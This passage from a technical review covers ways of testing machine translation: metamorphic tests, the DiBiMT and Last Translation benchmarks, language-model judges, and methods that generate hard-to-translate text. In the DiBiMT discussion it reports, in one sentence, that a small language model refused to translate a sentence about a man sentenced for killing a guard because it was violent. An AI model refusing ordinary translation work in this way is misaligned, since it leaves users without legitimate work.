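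### Comparing translations of related sentences

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that in metamorphic testing, the tester defines how a certain change to the input should affect the output, makes the change and checks whether the two outputs fit that expectation. The method needs neither probabilities nor a correct translation. Software engineers have used it since 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to specify.

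He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, assumed that replacing one noun or adjective should leave the grammatical structure of the translation almost unchanged. They used BERT to suggest replacements for words in 200 English news sentences and had Google and Microsoft translate all the versions into Chinese. They then parsed the translations and added up the differences in how often each grammatical relation occurred. In one example, Google translated "I live on campus with smart people" correctly, but when "tall" replaced "smart", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall".

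The program reported problems with Microsoft's translator on 100 of the 200 sentences. Seventy of these reports were correct, meaning there was an error in the original translation or in the altered version that differed most from it. The test took about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for translations. A stricter threshold raised the share of correct reports to 86% but produced fewer reports.

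The false alarms had three causes, according to He and colleagues. BERT sometimes produced nonsense, such as "on the fact" in place of "on the way". The parser made mistakes, and some sentences have several correct translations with different structures, such as the equivalents of "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

Their method can catch a wrong sense if it changes the grammar. In "The most elite public universities admit a considerably larger percentage of students", Google translated "admit" with a Chinese verb that means admitting something is true, so the rest of the sentence became something the universities acknowledged. A wrong noun in the same position usually doesn't change the grammar in this way.

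*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents TransRepair, which compares the words of translations instead of their grammar. It replaces a word in a sentence with one that is very similar according to two sets of word embeddings. It then compares the Chinese translations of the two sentences, leaving out a passage that differs between them so that the replaced word doesn't count. If the remaining text differs too much, it reports an error. Two of the researchers checked 298 of Google's translations by hand. TransRepair reported 113 of these as errors, of which 91 really were inconsistent, and missed 16 other inconsistent ones.

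The false alarms included translations that used different Chinese phrases for "not yet". The misses included an added character meaning "but", which changed too little text to cross the threshold. Only three of the 400 altered English sentences were bad. One was "He was a sort spirit with a big heart". The program that generated the test had replaced "kind" with "sort", but the two words are similar only when "kind" is a noun, and here it was an adjective.

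Both methods miss a mistake that a system makes in both sentences, because the translations look consistent. If the system wrongly translates "spring" as *Quelle* with and without "hot", neither method will detect the mistake. An inconsistency also doesn't show which of the two translations is wrong.

### One mistranslation, two verdicts

In the example from the subtitles, adding "large" changed *öffnet den Kofferraum* to *öffnet den großen Stiefel* and left the rest of the German the same. The lookup finds *Stiefel* in the footwear cluster and reports an error.

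TransRepair's comparison would find no error. The mistranslated noun stands next to the new adjective, so the program discards both when it removes the passages that differ, *Kofferraum* and *großen Stiefel*. The remaining text is identical in the two translations and gets a perfect consistency score. The structural comparison would miss the error too. Its parser should count one additional relation, between *großen* and its noun, and a correct translation with *den großen Kofferraum* would have the same one. A difference of one is below even the threshold of 4 that He and colleagues suggest for finding as many errors as possible.

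This matters for the choice of method because a general metamorphic test is weakest when the change is next to the homograph, and those changes worked best in 2020. The test is better at finding errors elsewhere in the sentence, such as the one involving the tall person on campus, which a lookup for one noun misses.

| Method | What it needs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned-word lookup (Emelin and colleagues) | Translations, an aligner and a list of words per sense | Counting a correct word as wrong because the list gives only one of its meanings |
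| Search of the whole translation (Raganato and colleagues) | Translations and the same kind of list | Finding no listed word, or one that translates something else |
| Contrastive scoring (Rios and colleagues) | Probabilities, a human translation and wrong versions of it | Passing a system that would write something else |
| Structural comparison (He and colleagues) | Translations of both sentences and a parser | Missing a wrong noun in an unchanged structure |
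| Text comparison (Sun and colleagues) | Translations of both sentences | Reporting synonyms as errors |

A tester can combine the approaches by requiring only that the homograph's translation stay in the same sense cluster when the adjective is added. The 2020 definition of a successful attack is a metamorphic test of this kind, but it also requires the first translation to be correct and the second to have the predicted error. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) instead removes context from a sentence and checks that the translation keeps its core meaning. For the boot sentence, that would mean starting with "large" and taking it out.

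Some testers now ask a language model to judge translations, which avoids lists. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a judge may rely on how fluent or plausible a translation sounds even when it is given the source sentence. As a simple control, a tester can show the judge *Öffnet den großen Stiefel*, which is good German, once with the sentence about the driver and once with an English sentence about opening a large ski boot. If the judge approves both, it isn't using the English enough.

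With any method, even a low rate of false alarms matters when real errors are rare. Suppose 400 of 10,000 perturbed sentences cause a real error. If the lookup finds all of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,600, it will report 496 errors, nearly a fifth of them false. Emelin and colleagues had people check the English sentences but report no human check of the translations, so the accuracy of their lookup is unknown. A bilingual person could read all 496 flagged translations in a day or two, along with a sample of those that the lookup passed or couldn't classify.

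## Hand-written test sets and how current systems score on them

No one checked the automatic marks in the 2020 study, so some of the recorded errors may have been correct translations. People can instead choose each test sentence and write down which translations are acceptable. This limits a test to hundreds or a few thousand sentences, but the test needs no training data and works for any system that produces translations. DiBiMT does this for ambiguous words, and the Last Translation Benchmark does it for anything that 2026 systems get wrong.

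### Good and bad words for each sentence

Martelli and colleagues built DiBiMT from 667 English sentences, each containing one ambiguous noun or verb, for translation into Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Russian, Slovene and Spanish. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet and Wiktionary, so the dictionaries had already specified the ambiguous word's meaning. Six annotators discarded about 30% of the 948 candidates, including those whose context did not make the meaning clear.

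For each sentence and language, the annotators listed good and bad translations. For "shot" in "He poured a shot of whiskey", the good German words include *Gläschen* (a small glass), and the bad ones include *Schlag* (a blow) and *Injektion*. The first draft of the lists came from BabelNet, but the annotators rejected about 60% of its good words. They added two thirds of the good words on the final lists themselves.

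A program reduces each translation to dictionary forms and looks for words from both lists. German needed extra rules, for instance to put split verbs back together, so that *legte ... zurück* counts as *zurücklegen* (to cover a distance). The main measure is

accuracy = good / (good + bad)

Translations that match neither list, and the 1% or so that match both, are undecided and don't count. The table below shows results for systems from 2023 and 2024. Its last column gives the lowest and highest possible share of correct German translations, with all undecided translations counted as wrong for the lowest and as right for the highest.

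| System | Accuracy, all languages | Accuracy, German | On neither list, German | Possible share correct, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1% | 77.2% | 15.8% | 64–81% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 69.8% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 50–83% |
| DeepL | 65.7% | 81.9% | 4.4% | 77–83% |
| Google Translate | 56.9% | 62.4% | 9.0% | 56–66% |
| OPUS, one model per language | 36.0% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 27–50% |

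DeepL has the highest published accuracy in German, but the ranges for the top three systems overlap, so their true order could differ. All three clearly outperformed OPUS, a small conventional system.

### Translations on neither list

In the first version, 58% of the translations across all 22 systems and eight languages matched neither list. The annotators then read the unmatched translations from seven of the systems and extended the lists, which reduced the unmatched share to about 38%. Average accuracy for the same translations rose from 28.5% to 48.1%. These averages imply that the share of translations on a good list rose from roughly 12% to 29%, while the share on a bad list stayed near 30%, so nearly all the newly matched translations were correct.

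Accuracy rose about as much for the 15 systems whose translations the annotators had not read as for the seven whose translations they had, so the additions didn't favour those seven.

Some of the translations that still match neither list are acceptable, such as a Bulgarian translation of "She needed a fix of chocolate" that only mentions needing chocolate. Others aren't translations at all. One small language model refused to translate a sentence about a man sentenced to life for killing a guard, on the grounds that the sentence was violent. For GPT-4, which was not among the seven systems, 25% of translations remained unmatched. Many of these probably use correct synonyms, in which case 71.1% is too low.

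### Falling back on the most common meaning

A second measure, sense frequency influence (SFI), gives rare senses more weight. If the right sense is the sixth most common for that word in WordNet's ranking, the sentence counts six times as much as one where the right sense is the most common:

SFI = sum of ranks over good translations / sum of ranks over good and bad translations

For GPT-4, the weighting lowers the score from 71.1% to 64.4%, and for the average system from 48.3% to 38.7%. Martelli and colleagues found that average accuracy was 34.5 points lower for senses ranked ninth or below in frequency than for the most common sense. The number of senses mattered less, with accuracy 22.6 points lower for words with 14 or more senses than for words with fewer than six. That drop was 17.2 points for the ten best systems and 27.0 for the others. For rare senses, the two groups' drops differed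 by only about 5 points.

In 76% of the errors, the system chose a sense more common than the right one. Picking among the wrong senses at random would give that result about half the time. The average word in DiBiMT has 10.56 senses and the right one ranks 5.38th, so 4.38 of the 9.56 wrong senses, or 46%, are more common. The chance rate is somewhat higher for the errors themselves, because systems make more errors when the right sense is rare. The weighted scores imply that the right sense ranks about 6.4th out of 11.6 in the sentences that systems got wrong, which puts the chance rate at about 51%.

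Even that may be too low, because one German word can translate several senses of an English word, and Martelli and colleagues then assign the error to the most common of them. If every wrong word covered two senses picked at random, at least one would be more common than the right sense in about 78% of errors. That is slightly above the observed 76%, so the observed figure is weak evidence on its own.

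Better evidence is that systems chose the single most common sense in 51% of their errors. Chance would give about 9%, or 19% if each wrong word covered two senses. GPT-4 made fewer errors than the average system but chose the most common sense in the same share of them.

This shortcut is simpler than the one in "the hot spring of 1988", because a system that defaults to a word's most common meaning can go wrong without a misleading word nearby. DiBiMT sentences may contain attractors by accident, but nobody selected them for that, so the test can't measure how much a neighbouring word contributes to errors. Some sentences may also be hard because they are odd. Many English speakers would hesitate over "Bark the roof of a hut", and the comparison includes no human translators.

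Another experiment tested whether systems lack the right word or rank a wrong one above it. A translation program normally keeps several candidate translations and outputs the most probable. Martelli and colleagues had nine open models produce 100 candidates per sentence. For a version of Meta's NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy was 54.0% using the most probable candidate and 68.2% when a sentence counted as correct if any of the 100 candidates had a good translation. The single-language OPUS models went from 35.8% to 57.3%. A hundred candidates will sometimes include the right word by luck, but these systems often seem to have had a correct translation available and given a wrong one a higher probability.

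### What standard scores show about ambiguous words

Developers usually compare systems by using a general metric to score their translations of ordinary text. Martelli and colleagues tested whether this reveals problems with ambiguous words. They scored ten open models on two standard test sets, one of general web text and one of medical abstracts, using four metrics, including BLEU and COMET. They then compared the resulting rankings with the DiBiMT ranking.

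The metrics and DiBiMT accuracy mostly ranked the models similarly. In German, COMET on the general text ordered 42 of the 45 pairs of models the same way as DiBiMT. Chinese was an exception, with little agreement on the general text. But the metrics differed far less between models than DiBiMT accuracy did. From the smallest NLLB model to the largest, DiBiMT accuracy rose from 40.6% to 57.8%, while all four metrics improved modestly.

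Martelli and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation is unsuitable for studying these errors. That goes a little too far, since a developer could usually have used it to find out which model handles ambiguity better. But the metrics can't show how often a system fails. Part of the reason may be that ordinary sentences contain fewer words in rare senses. The experiment changed both the metric and the sentences, so it can't separate their effects.

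### A collection of known failures

Zouhar and colleagues asked volunteers to find anything that current systems translate badly, rather than starting from one kind of difficulty. The first version of their Last Translation Benchmark, from September 2026, has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Most are short texts, and 73% are for translation into English.

A volunteer entered a sentence with a correct translation and saw translations of it from up to ten systems. The volunteer then wrote one or more *verification rules*, conditions that a correct translation of that sentence must meet. For the sentence about submitting a paper to a workshop, the rule accepts *Artikel* or *Paper* and excludes *Papier*. A language model, acting as the verifier, checked every translation against every rule.

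An example qualified only if the volunteer's translation passed and all but two of the systems failed. Another bilingual speaker then checked that the error mattered and that a human expert could have translated the sentence correctly. Under the instructions, "We looked for a match" is too ambiguous to use, but "We wanted to start a fire so we looked for a match" is acceptable.

The volunteers saw the systems' translations while they wrote, so the benchmark is adversarial and depends on the systems they saw. Its scores therefore don't measure how often systems make errors on ordinary text.

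The published scores are for 911 text examples, which Zouhar and colleagues chose partly because they were the hardest. The table shows how many translations passed all their rules when Gemma 4, an open model from Google, checked them. It also shows general quality ratings from 0 to 100 by Gemma 4 and by people.

| Translator | Passes all rules | Gemma 4's rating | People's rating, without rules | People's rating, with rules |
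|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human score of 99.1% is high by design, because an example could enter the benchmark only if Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed its human translation. The score therefore shows that a second verifier almost always agreed with Gemini. Two smaller models were less reliable and rejected 9% and 10% of the same translations. A tester who uses a small model as the verifier should first run it on translations known to be correct.

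All four systems in the table were among the ten that volunteers tried to defeat. Of the other 19 systems tested, which volunteers never saw, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest, at 21.0%. The examples are therefore hard for other systems too, although most of those 19 are weaker models. Stronger models have come out since the benchmark's first version, so these scores may already be out of date.

### Why a general judge misses the errors

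Zouhar and colleagues used six language models as judges, and all six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones. Gemma 4 rated them 83.4, against 78.3 for the human translations, although more than half of the machine translations broke a rule. Gemma 4's input included the source, the translation and a description of the rating scale, but not the rules.

The judges could be right, because the volunteers weren't necessarily professional translators and a translation with one wrong word might be better in every other respect. To check, 22 people fluent in the relevant languages rated translations of 317 examples. They rated the human translations higher even before they saw the rules, by 81.4 to 77.0. After they saw the rules, the gap widened to 90.8 against 68.1.

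The second comparison favours the human translators, because the same volunteer wrote both the translation and the rules. The first comparison doesn't have this problem, and its result still contradicts the raters' judgments. But the gap in the first comparison is small, so the raters either missed many of the errors or thought them less serious than the volunteers did.

Zouhar and colleagues' explanation is that judging a translation takes much the same understanding as producing it. A model that misses the clue to the nurses' gender while translating will probably miss it while judging. Gemma 4 rated its own translations above those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini's passed the rules more than three times as often. A rule gives the verifier information that the translator didn't have, and checking a translation for one particular word is much easier than deciding whether it is good.

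The choice of language model also mattered less with rules. Zouhar and colleagues measured how much higher a model ranked its own translations than the other models ranked them. For Gemma 4, this bias was 27.7% as a general judge and 9.0% as a verifier. The systems' ranking by rules also agreed much better with the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.91) than the judges' rankings did (0.35), although this comparison covers only six systems and the human translators.

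Learned metrics did even worse. A version of COMET that doesn't use a human reference gave the human translations 60.4, lower than all 29 systems. It gave Google Translate 69.8, one of the highest scores, although Google Translate passed only 2.9% of the examples. Metrics that do use a reference can't fairly compare the human translations with the systems, because here the human translation is the reference.

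### Hints and giveaways

When Zouhar and colleagues also put the rules into the translation prompt, the language models' average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. They conclude that the models can meet the requirements but can't identify what makes a sentence difficult.

Any current model has learned that "paper" can mean an article, so a hint may be enough for the sentence about the workshop. But the rule also supplies the right German words. In a harder case, the source is a question in Sandawe, a Tanzanian language with few speakers. The rule reveals that the question asks for someone's name, so a model could satisfy it without understanding any Sandawe.

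Zouhar and colleagues print 21 examples with rules. In roughly two thirds of them, the rules reveal the meaning of the difficult phrase or name a right or wrong word. The rest only describe a requirement, such as keeping a pun, staying under 20 characters or leaving an ambiguous Latin prophecy ambiguous. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their points, so the proportion in the whole benchmark could differ. Still, much of the rise probably comes from rules that give away the answer.

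The improvement extended beyond the exact words in the rules. The average rating from general judges rose from 68.6 to 85.9, and the translations came closer to the human ones.

In another version of the experiment, the models wrote their own rules before translating, and only 13.0% of the translations passed. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extra reasoning. The low pass rate shows that the models seldom both identify the difficulty and work out how to resolve it on their own, but it doesn't show which of the two steps fails.

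A hint that points to the difficulty without resolving it would distinguish the two cases. For the workshop sentence, the prompt could say "Take care with the word 'paper'". If the model then writes *Artikel*, it had overlooked the difficulty. If it still writes *Papier* and succeeds only with the full rule, it needed the answer. A tester should also give the same kind of hint about an easy word, in case any extra instruction improves the translation.

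Man, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DMDTEval*, tried something similar with smaller models by telling them the subject area of a text. They used a word aligner to find words whose usual translation differs between areas such as law, news and science, then marked these words in the test sentences by hand. They measured disambiguation as the share of marked words that a system translated correctly for the subject area. In one legal text, a small Qwen model translated "system" with a Chinese word for a technical system. When the prompt named the area as law, the model used the word for a framework.

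The average effect on overall quality was much smaller. Naming the subject area in a plain translation request raised the Qwen model's BLEU score for English into Chinese from 32.4 to 33.0. BLEU covers every word in the translation, so it can't show how many ambiguous words the hint fixed.

A text's subject area also doesn't always determine what a word means. Man and colleagues give the Chinese word for "energy" as the right translation of "power" in science, but in physics power and energy are different quantities with different Chinese names. A tester who accepted only one translation per subject would mark the correct physics term as wrong.

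### Which of the examples concern shortcuts

Two linguists labelled the sources of difficulty in part of the benchmark, and a language model then labelled all of it. The label for polysemy, where a word has several meanings, appears 946 times, and the label for collocation, where certain words habitually go together, appears 319 times. An example can have several labels, so these two together cover at most 37% of the examples.

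Polysemy most closely matches the errors that homograph tests are designed to find. Collocation matches them less closely than its name suggests, because it covers sentences in which a system fails to recognise that words belong together. In "the hot spring of 1988", the system instead relies on a familiar combination where it shouldn't. Some of the 128 "garden-path" examples are a better match. In "He has 2 electrons. Xe has 54 electrons.", "He" is the symbol for helium but looks like the pronoun, which is almost always what the word means.

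The 1,082 metaphors may include idioms that systems translate piece by piece, which may also be a shortcut. The 453 slang examples and many of the 986 involving cultural knowledge instead depend on facts that a system may never have learned. Picture and audio inputs, length limits and refusals to translate also have little to do with shortcuts.

The labels describe what makes a sentence hard, not why a system failed. Because they come with the dataset, a tester can still select the polysemy examples, look up their ambiguous words in public parallel text and calculate a separate score for the examples with a strong artifact.

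Testing a system on several target languages can help locate the cause of an error. If the system makes the same mistake with a word in several languages, it has probably misread the source. Zouhar and colleagues adapted 100 examples to five new languages by having a language model rewrite the rules and the human translations. About 31% passed both the automatic filters and a human check. Examples that were difficult because the source was hard to understand transferred well, but a rule about grammatical gender doesn't apply in Chinese or Persian.

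### Near 95% on English sense labels

These low scores are hard to reconcile with results from English sense labelling, in which a system reads a sentence with one marked word and picks its meaning from a list of WordNet definitions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models now score about 95% on the standard test. Errors in the answer key are now large enough to decide which model ranks first.

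The review started from a version of the test that earlier researchers had already corrected. Three lexicographers reviewed the 363 items, out of 4,917, where at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the key. They changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. In the old key for one item, "the past week" meant a week starting on Sunday, but the lexicographers chose the sense of any seven days.

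Philippov and colleagues then scored the same GPT-5.5 answers against three versions of the answer key, getting 85.4% with the original, 91.8% with the earlier correction and 95.6% with their own correction. Accuracy on DiBiMT also rose when the annotators extended its lists, so in both cases part of the apparent error came from the marking.

The method favours GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers could change an answer only where GPT-5.5 had disputed it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained nearly as much from the last correction (3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5). Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, and the differences among the three models were too small to be statistically reliable. The experts often disagreed on the hardest items. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, all three models scored nearly 99%.

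Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94.9% on labelling English word senses and 43.7% on the Last Translation Benchmark. Much of the difference comes from the choice of sentences. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 61.6% on the sense-labelling test, which uses ordinary text, but about 13% on the DiBiMT sentences. The Last Translation Benchmark is even more selective, since it includes only examples that most systems failed, and many of those examples don't involve word senses.

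Unlike a translation request, a sense-labelling question also marks the ambiguous word and lists its possible meanings, so the model can't overlook the ambiguity. Philippov and colleagues describe their scores as an upper limit on what the models would achieve without the list.

Martelli and colleagues took the encoder, the part of the network that processes the English sentence, from each of ten older translation models and trained a small classifier on its output to label word senses. The classifier's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with how accurately the full model translated word senses. This suggests that those models' errors began in the encoder.

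A tester can compare the two abilities in a current language model by using the same sentence for both. The tester asks what "paper" means in the sentence about the workshop, then asks for a German translation in a separate conversation. If the model answers "an article" but writes *Papier*, it can recognise the right sense but doesn't use it when translating. If it also gives the wrong meaning in English, the problem is in how it understands the sentence. The question should not list the possible meanings, because the list would include the one the model had missed.

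## Using a substitute model to find or create hard sentences

A tester can find or write hard sentences using a *substitute model*, which stands in for the tested system. The substitute can be another translation system or a model that predicts how well systems will translate a text. The tester then doesn't need volunteers to write sentences by hand, as they did for the Last Translation Benchmark, or access to training data, which the 2020 attack required and most developers keep secret. Researchers turned to such methods in 2025 and 2026 largely because ordinary test sets had become too easy for strong systems.

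### How easy the standard tests became

The best-known test sets come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which holds a yearly competition. In 2024, human annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100. From English into Spanish, the top systems made hardly any errors. Such a test can't separate good systems from each other and leaves few failures to study.

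The organisers changed their approach the next year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) has the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The new test had more complex source texts, which systems received as whole documents. Two were literary texts of roughly 5,000 words each, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025).

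The AI company Cohere later had people check one strong system's translations of both the 2024 and 2026 tests. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one major error in 15.8% of the 2024 segments and 24.0% of the 2026 segments, averaged over nine languages. The share rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Mexican Spanish, fell from 29.9% to 19.3% for Korean, and barely changed for Italian. The figures for single languages are uncertain because the two checks took place in different months with partly different annotators. If WMT26, like WMT25, used segments of about 100 words, some of the rise comes from length, since most WMT24 segments were shorter and a longer segment has more room for an error.

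### Predicting difficulty from the source text alone

Choosing harder texts by hand is slow, so Proietti and colleagues looked for a program that could do it. The best they found was Sentinel-src, a network that uses only the source text to predict how good its translations will be. It was trained on source texts and the scores people gave their translations in earlier WMT competitions. Without the translations themselves, it can learn only which features of a source text tend to go with low scores.

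The first Sentinel, from 2024, was designed to learn spurious correlations between source texts and scores, because a quality metric can look accurate by exploiting them. Proietti and colleagues argue that those correlations are what a tester needs to predict difficulty. They trained two new versions, Sentinel-src-24 and Sentinel-src-25, on more data.

For each system, they used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the translated texts by difficulty, then averaged the results over systems and languages. Sentinel-src-24 reached 0.182. Text length alone reached 0.121, and GPT-4o, prompted to judge difficulty, reached at most 0.080. If there were no ties, 0.182 would mean that Sentinel picks the worse-translated of two texts about 59% of the time. They put the maximum at 0.224, or about 61%, for a method that isn't given the system or the target language, because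 a text that is hard for one system is often easy for another.

Such weak predictions are still useful for selecting hard texts. A tester can score a large collection and keep only the texts with the lowest predicted quality. When Proietti and colleagues did this with the 2024 test, translations of the selected texts had a clearly lower average human score than those of a random selection. Choosing by length or by a language model's difficulty ratings was hardly better than chance. The texts that Sentinel rated hardest included headlines and the sentence "City get a nice easy draw at home", in which "City" is a football club. The easiest included the word "Washington" on its own.

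However, Sentinel relies too heavily on length to predict difficulty. Its predictions correlated with text length at 0.66, compared with 0.22 for difficulty based on human scores. Length is a typical dataset artifact because long texts are somewhat harder, and Sentinel's heavy reliance on it is a shortcut. This does little harm when Sentinel only chooses among existing texts, but it matters more when another program writes new texts to get a low score.

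A test set chosen with Sentinel is nearly model-agnostic. However, Sentinel learned from the errors of earlier systems, and its predictions fitted some systems better than others. Proietti and colleagues warn that such a set might be unusually hard for the commercial translator ONLINE-B and unusually easy for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Searching the web and rewriting by trial and error

The web is the largest supply of texts from which to select hard ones. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide it into about 3,200 topics and treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler looking for the best of many slot machines. On each try, the program found a text on one topic, three systems translated it into four languages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results. The program sometimes tried a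 new topic and otherwise returned to the one with the highest average difficulty so far. After 4,500 tries, about 6% of what a full search would take, it had found topics almost as hard as the hardest ten. Most of the top five were about law, and the first was the difference between a prison and a jail, which many languages don't express with two everyday words. When a learned metric called MetricX guided the search alone, the difficulty it measured kept rising, but difficulty according to Gemini fell from 6.5 to 5.6 on a 100-point scale. Using the average of the two judges avoided this.

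A language model can make an easy text harder instead of searching for a hard one. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called MT-breaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro is given a text and a system's translation of it, rewrites the text to cause more errors, and receives the new translation. After ten rounds, the program keeps the version whose translation has the lowest estimated quality. For example, "Another one has been found!" became "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!" On texts rewritten to defeat Gemini 2.5 Flash, that system's estimated quality fell from 89 to 77 and Google Translate's fell from 86 to 75, so much of the difficulty carried over. But Google Translate's score fell to 67 on texts aimed at it, so the researchers warn against using a set aimed at one system to compare systems. Professional human translators scored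 about the same as Gemini on the rewritten texts, which suggests that many of these texts are hard for anyone and don't expose a weakness specific to machines.

### Optimising a sentence token by token

MT-breaker depends on a language model's ideas about what is difficult. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, calculate the changes instead. Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), uses the gradients of Sentinel-src-25, so it gets the efficiency of a gradient attack without access to the tested system. It changes the text to lower this loss:

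loss = D + 20 × (−log P(acceptable)) + 50 × (1 − cos(h, average h))

*D* is Sentinel's predicted translation quality, which is low for hard texts. *P(acceptable)* comes from a classifier trained on sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, and it discourages ungrammatical text. In the last term, *h* is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the whole sentence. The program works on a group of 50 candidate sentences, called a beam, and this term keeps each one similar to the group's average.

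Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every sentence in the beam. This gives a quick estimate of what would happen if any token were replaced by any other.
2. Shortlist the 200 replacements with the largest gradients, leaving punctuation and recently changed positions alone.
3. Try 64 of these replacements on each sentence, one at a time, which gives about 3,200 new sentences.
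4. Calculate the actual loss of each new sentence, keep the 50 with the lowest loss, and add 15 others at random.

Keeping many candidates helps because a replacement that looks poor at first may lead to a better sentence later. The random additions stop the beam from filling up with near-copies.

Without further limits, this produces nonsense, which is hard to translate for an uninteresting reason. Kalikman and colleagues tried two remedies. ATO-Direct swaps only whole English words, usually one to three of them, and selects the sentence with the lowest perplexity under a Qwen language model from all those it has tried. ATO-TwoPhase allows word fragments in a first phase, then spends 40 steps making the result more fluent. The second phase aims solely for low perplexity, so the sentence stays hard to translate only by chance.

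They applied both versions to 200 short texts and had three systems, including Gemini 3 Flash, translate the results into five languages. They scored the translations with xCOMET, a learned metric that runs from 0 to 1 and needs no human translation. The average score was 0.93 for the original texts, 0.88 for texts rewritten by a paraphrasing model, 0.86 for ATO-Direct and 0.82 for ATO-TwoPhase. A "zero-shot" baseline, in which a language model replaced two words to make the text harder, also averaged 0.86. Gemini's score fell by 0.11, nearly as much as the weakest system's, which fell by 0.13.

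In the paper's appendix, replacing two words in each text with random common words lowered xCOMET to about 0.75, averaged over the same systems and languages. This was a larger drop than ATO achieved using gradients, whereas in the 2020 attack, selected adjectives worked better than random ones. The case for ATO therefore has to be that its sentences are better English than the randomly altered ones.

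### From the Iraq Study Group to the market

One of the published examples starts with "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." In the first phase, the program replaced "presented" with "banad" and "report" with "duo", then kept replacing words until the text read "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today." The second phase turned this into "Some other shopping clerk insulted anna at the supermarket today" and finally into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

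The new sentence keeps only "at" and "today" from the original and is about something else entirely. This is expected, because no part of the loss compares a candidate with the seed. The similarity term compares it only with the rest of the beam, so the whole beam can drift away from the seed.

Changing the meaning limits what a failure can show. In the 2020 attack, the seed's translation served as a control for everything except the added adjective. A translation of the Iraq sentence cannot serve as a control for a sentence about Marta, so the new sentence has to be tested on its own, against a correct translation that someone still has to write or check.

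The final sentence also doesn't look hard for a translation system. Its words are common and its grammar is simple, yet its estimated difficulty rose from 53% to 71%. Systems may in fact translate it badly, but an estimator error seems at least as likely.

Other outputs did cause visible errors in Meta's NLLB. ATO-Direct produced "it was my cable to assist you today", where the original presumably had "pleasure", and NLLB's Czech translation was about a telegram. ATO-TwoPhase produced a sentence saying that some methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes, and NLLB's German translation meant that they weren't helpful. NLLB replaced the odd phrase with something that would normally appear in such a sentence, which might be a shortcut. But "mince to people" has no clear meaning, so no translation of it is correct, and a human translator might well have guessed the same.

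### Training a language model to write hard text

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to do the rewriting, so that afterwards it needs no search. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several versions of the same text and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes versions with above-average rewards more likely:

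advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The reward is a weighted sum of five parts:

| Part | Weight | How the program calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1.0 | 5 × the fall in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2 |
| Meaning | 0.8 | +0.5 if the similarity to the original is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | A classifier's verdict on the English, from −1 to 1 |
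| Length | 0.4 | Highest near the original length, and −2 below half or above double |
| Grammar | 0.2 | 1 − 2 log(1 + number of errors), at least −2 |

Unlike ATO, this method rewards similarity to the original, but only up to a threshold. A rewrite that drops below the threshold loses 0.8 points in total, and a further fall of 0.16 in estimated quality makes up for that loss. Zogaj and colleagues tried a reward that kept increasing with similarity, but the model then made only tiny edits and broke down sooner. They say that faithfulness wasn't an explicit aim. One original sentence mocked Meghan's "attempt to flog poshness to the little people". The rewrite changed this to "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which is close to the opposite.

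Two small translation systems, NLLB and a Helsinki model, translated each text into Italian, and a version of COMET estimated the quality of each translation without a human translation for comparison. The average of the two estimates was the difficulty signal for training a Llama model to rewrite WMT25 texts. After training, the COMET score fell from 0.63 for the originals to 0.48 for the rewrites. Rewrites from the same Llama model without the training, given the same instructions, scored 0.64.

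The 0.48 is partly circular, because the same metric and translation systems supplied the reward. Two other results give further evidence that the rewrites are harder to translate. On WMT24, which wasn't in the training data, COMET fell from 0.74 to 0.54. People also rated NLLB's German translations of the rewrites much lower, although training had used only Italian. Neither result shows that the rewrites would be hard for a strong 2026 system, since NLLB and the Helsinki model are both far weaker.

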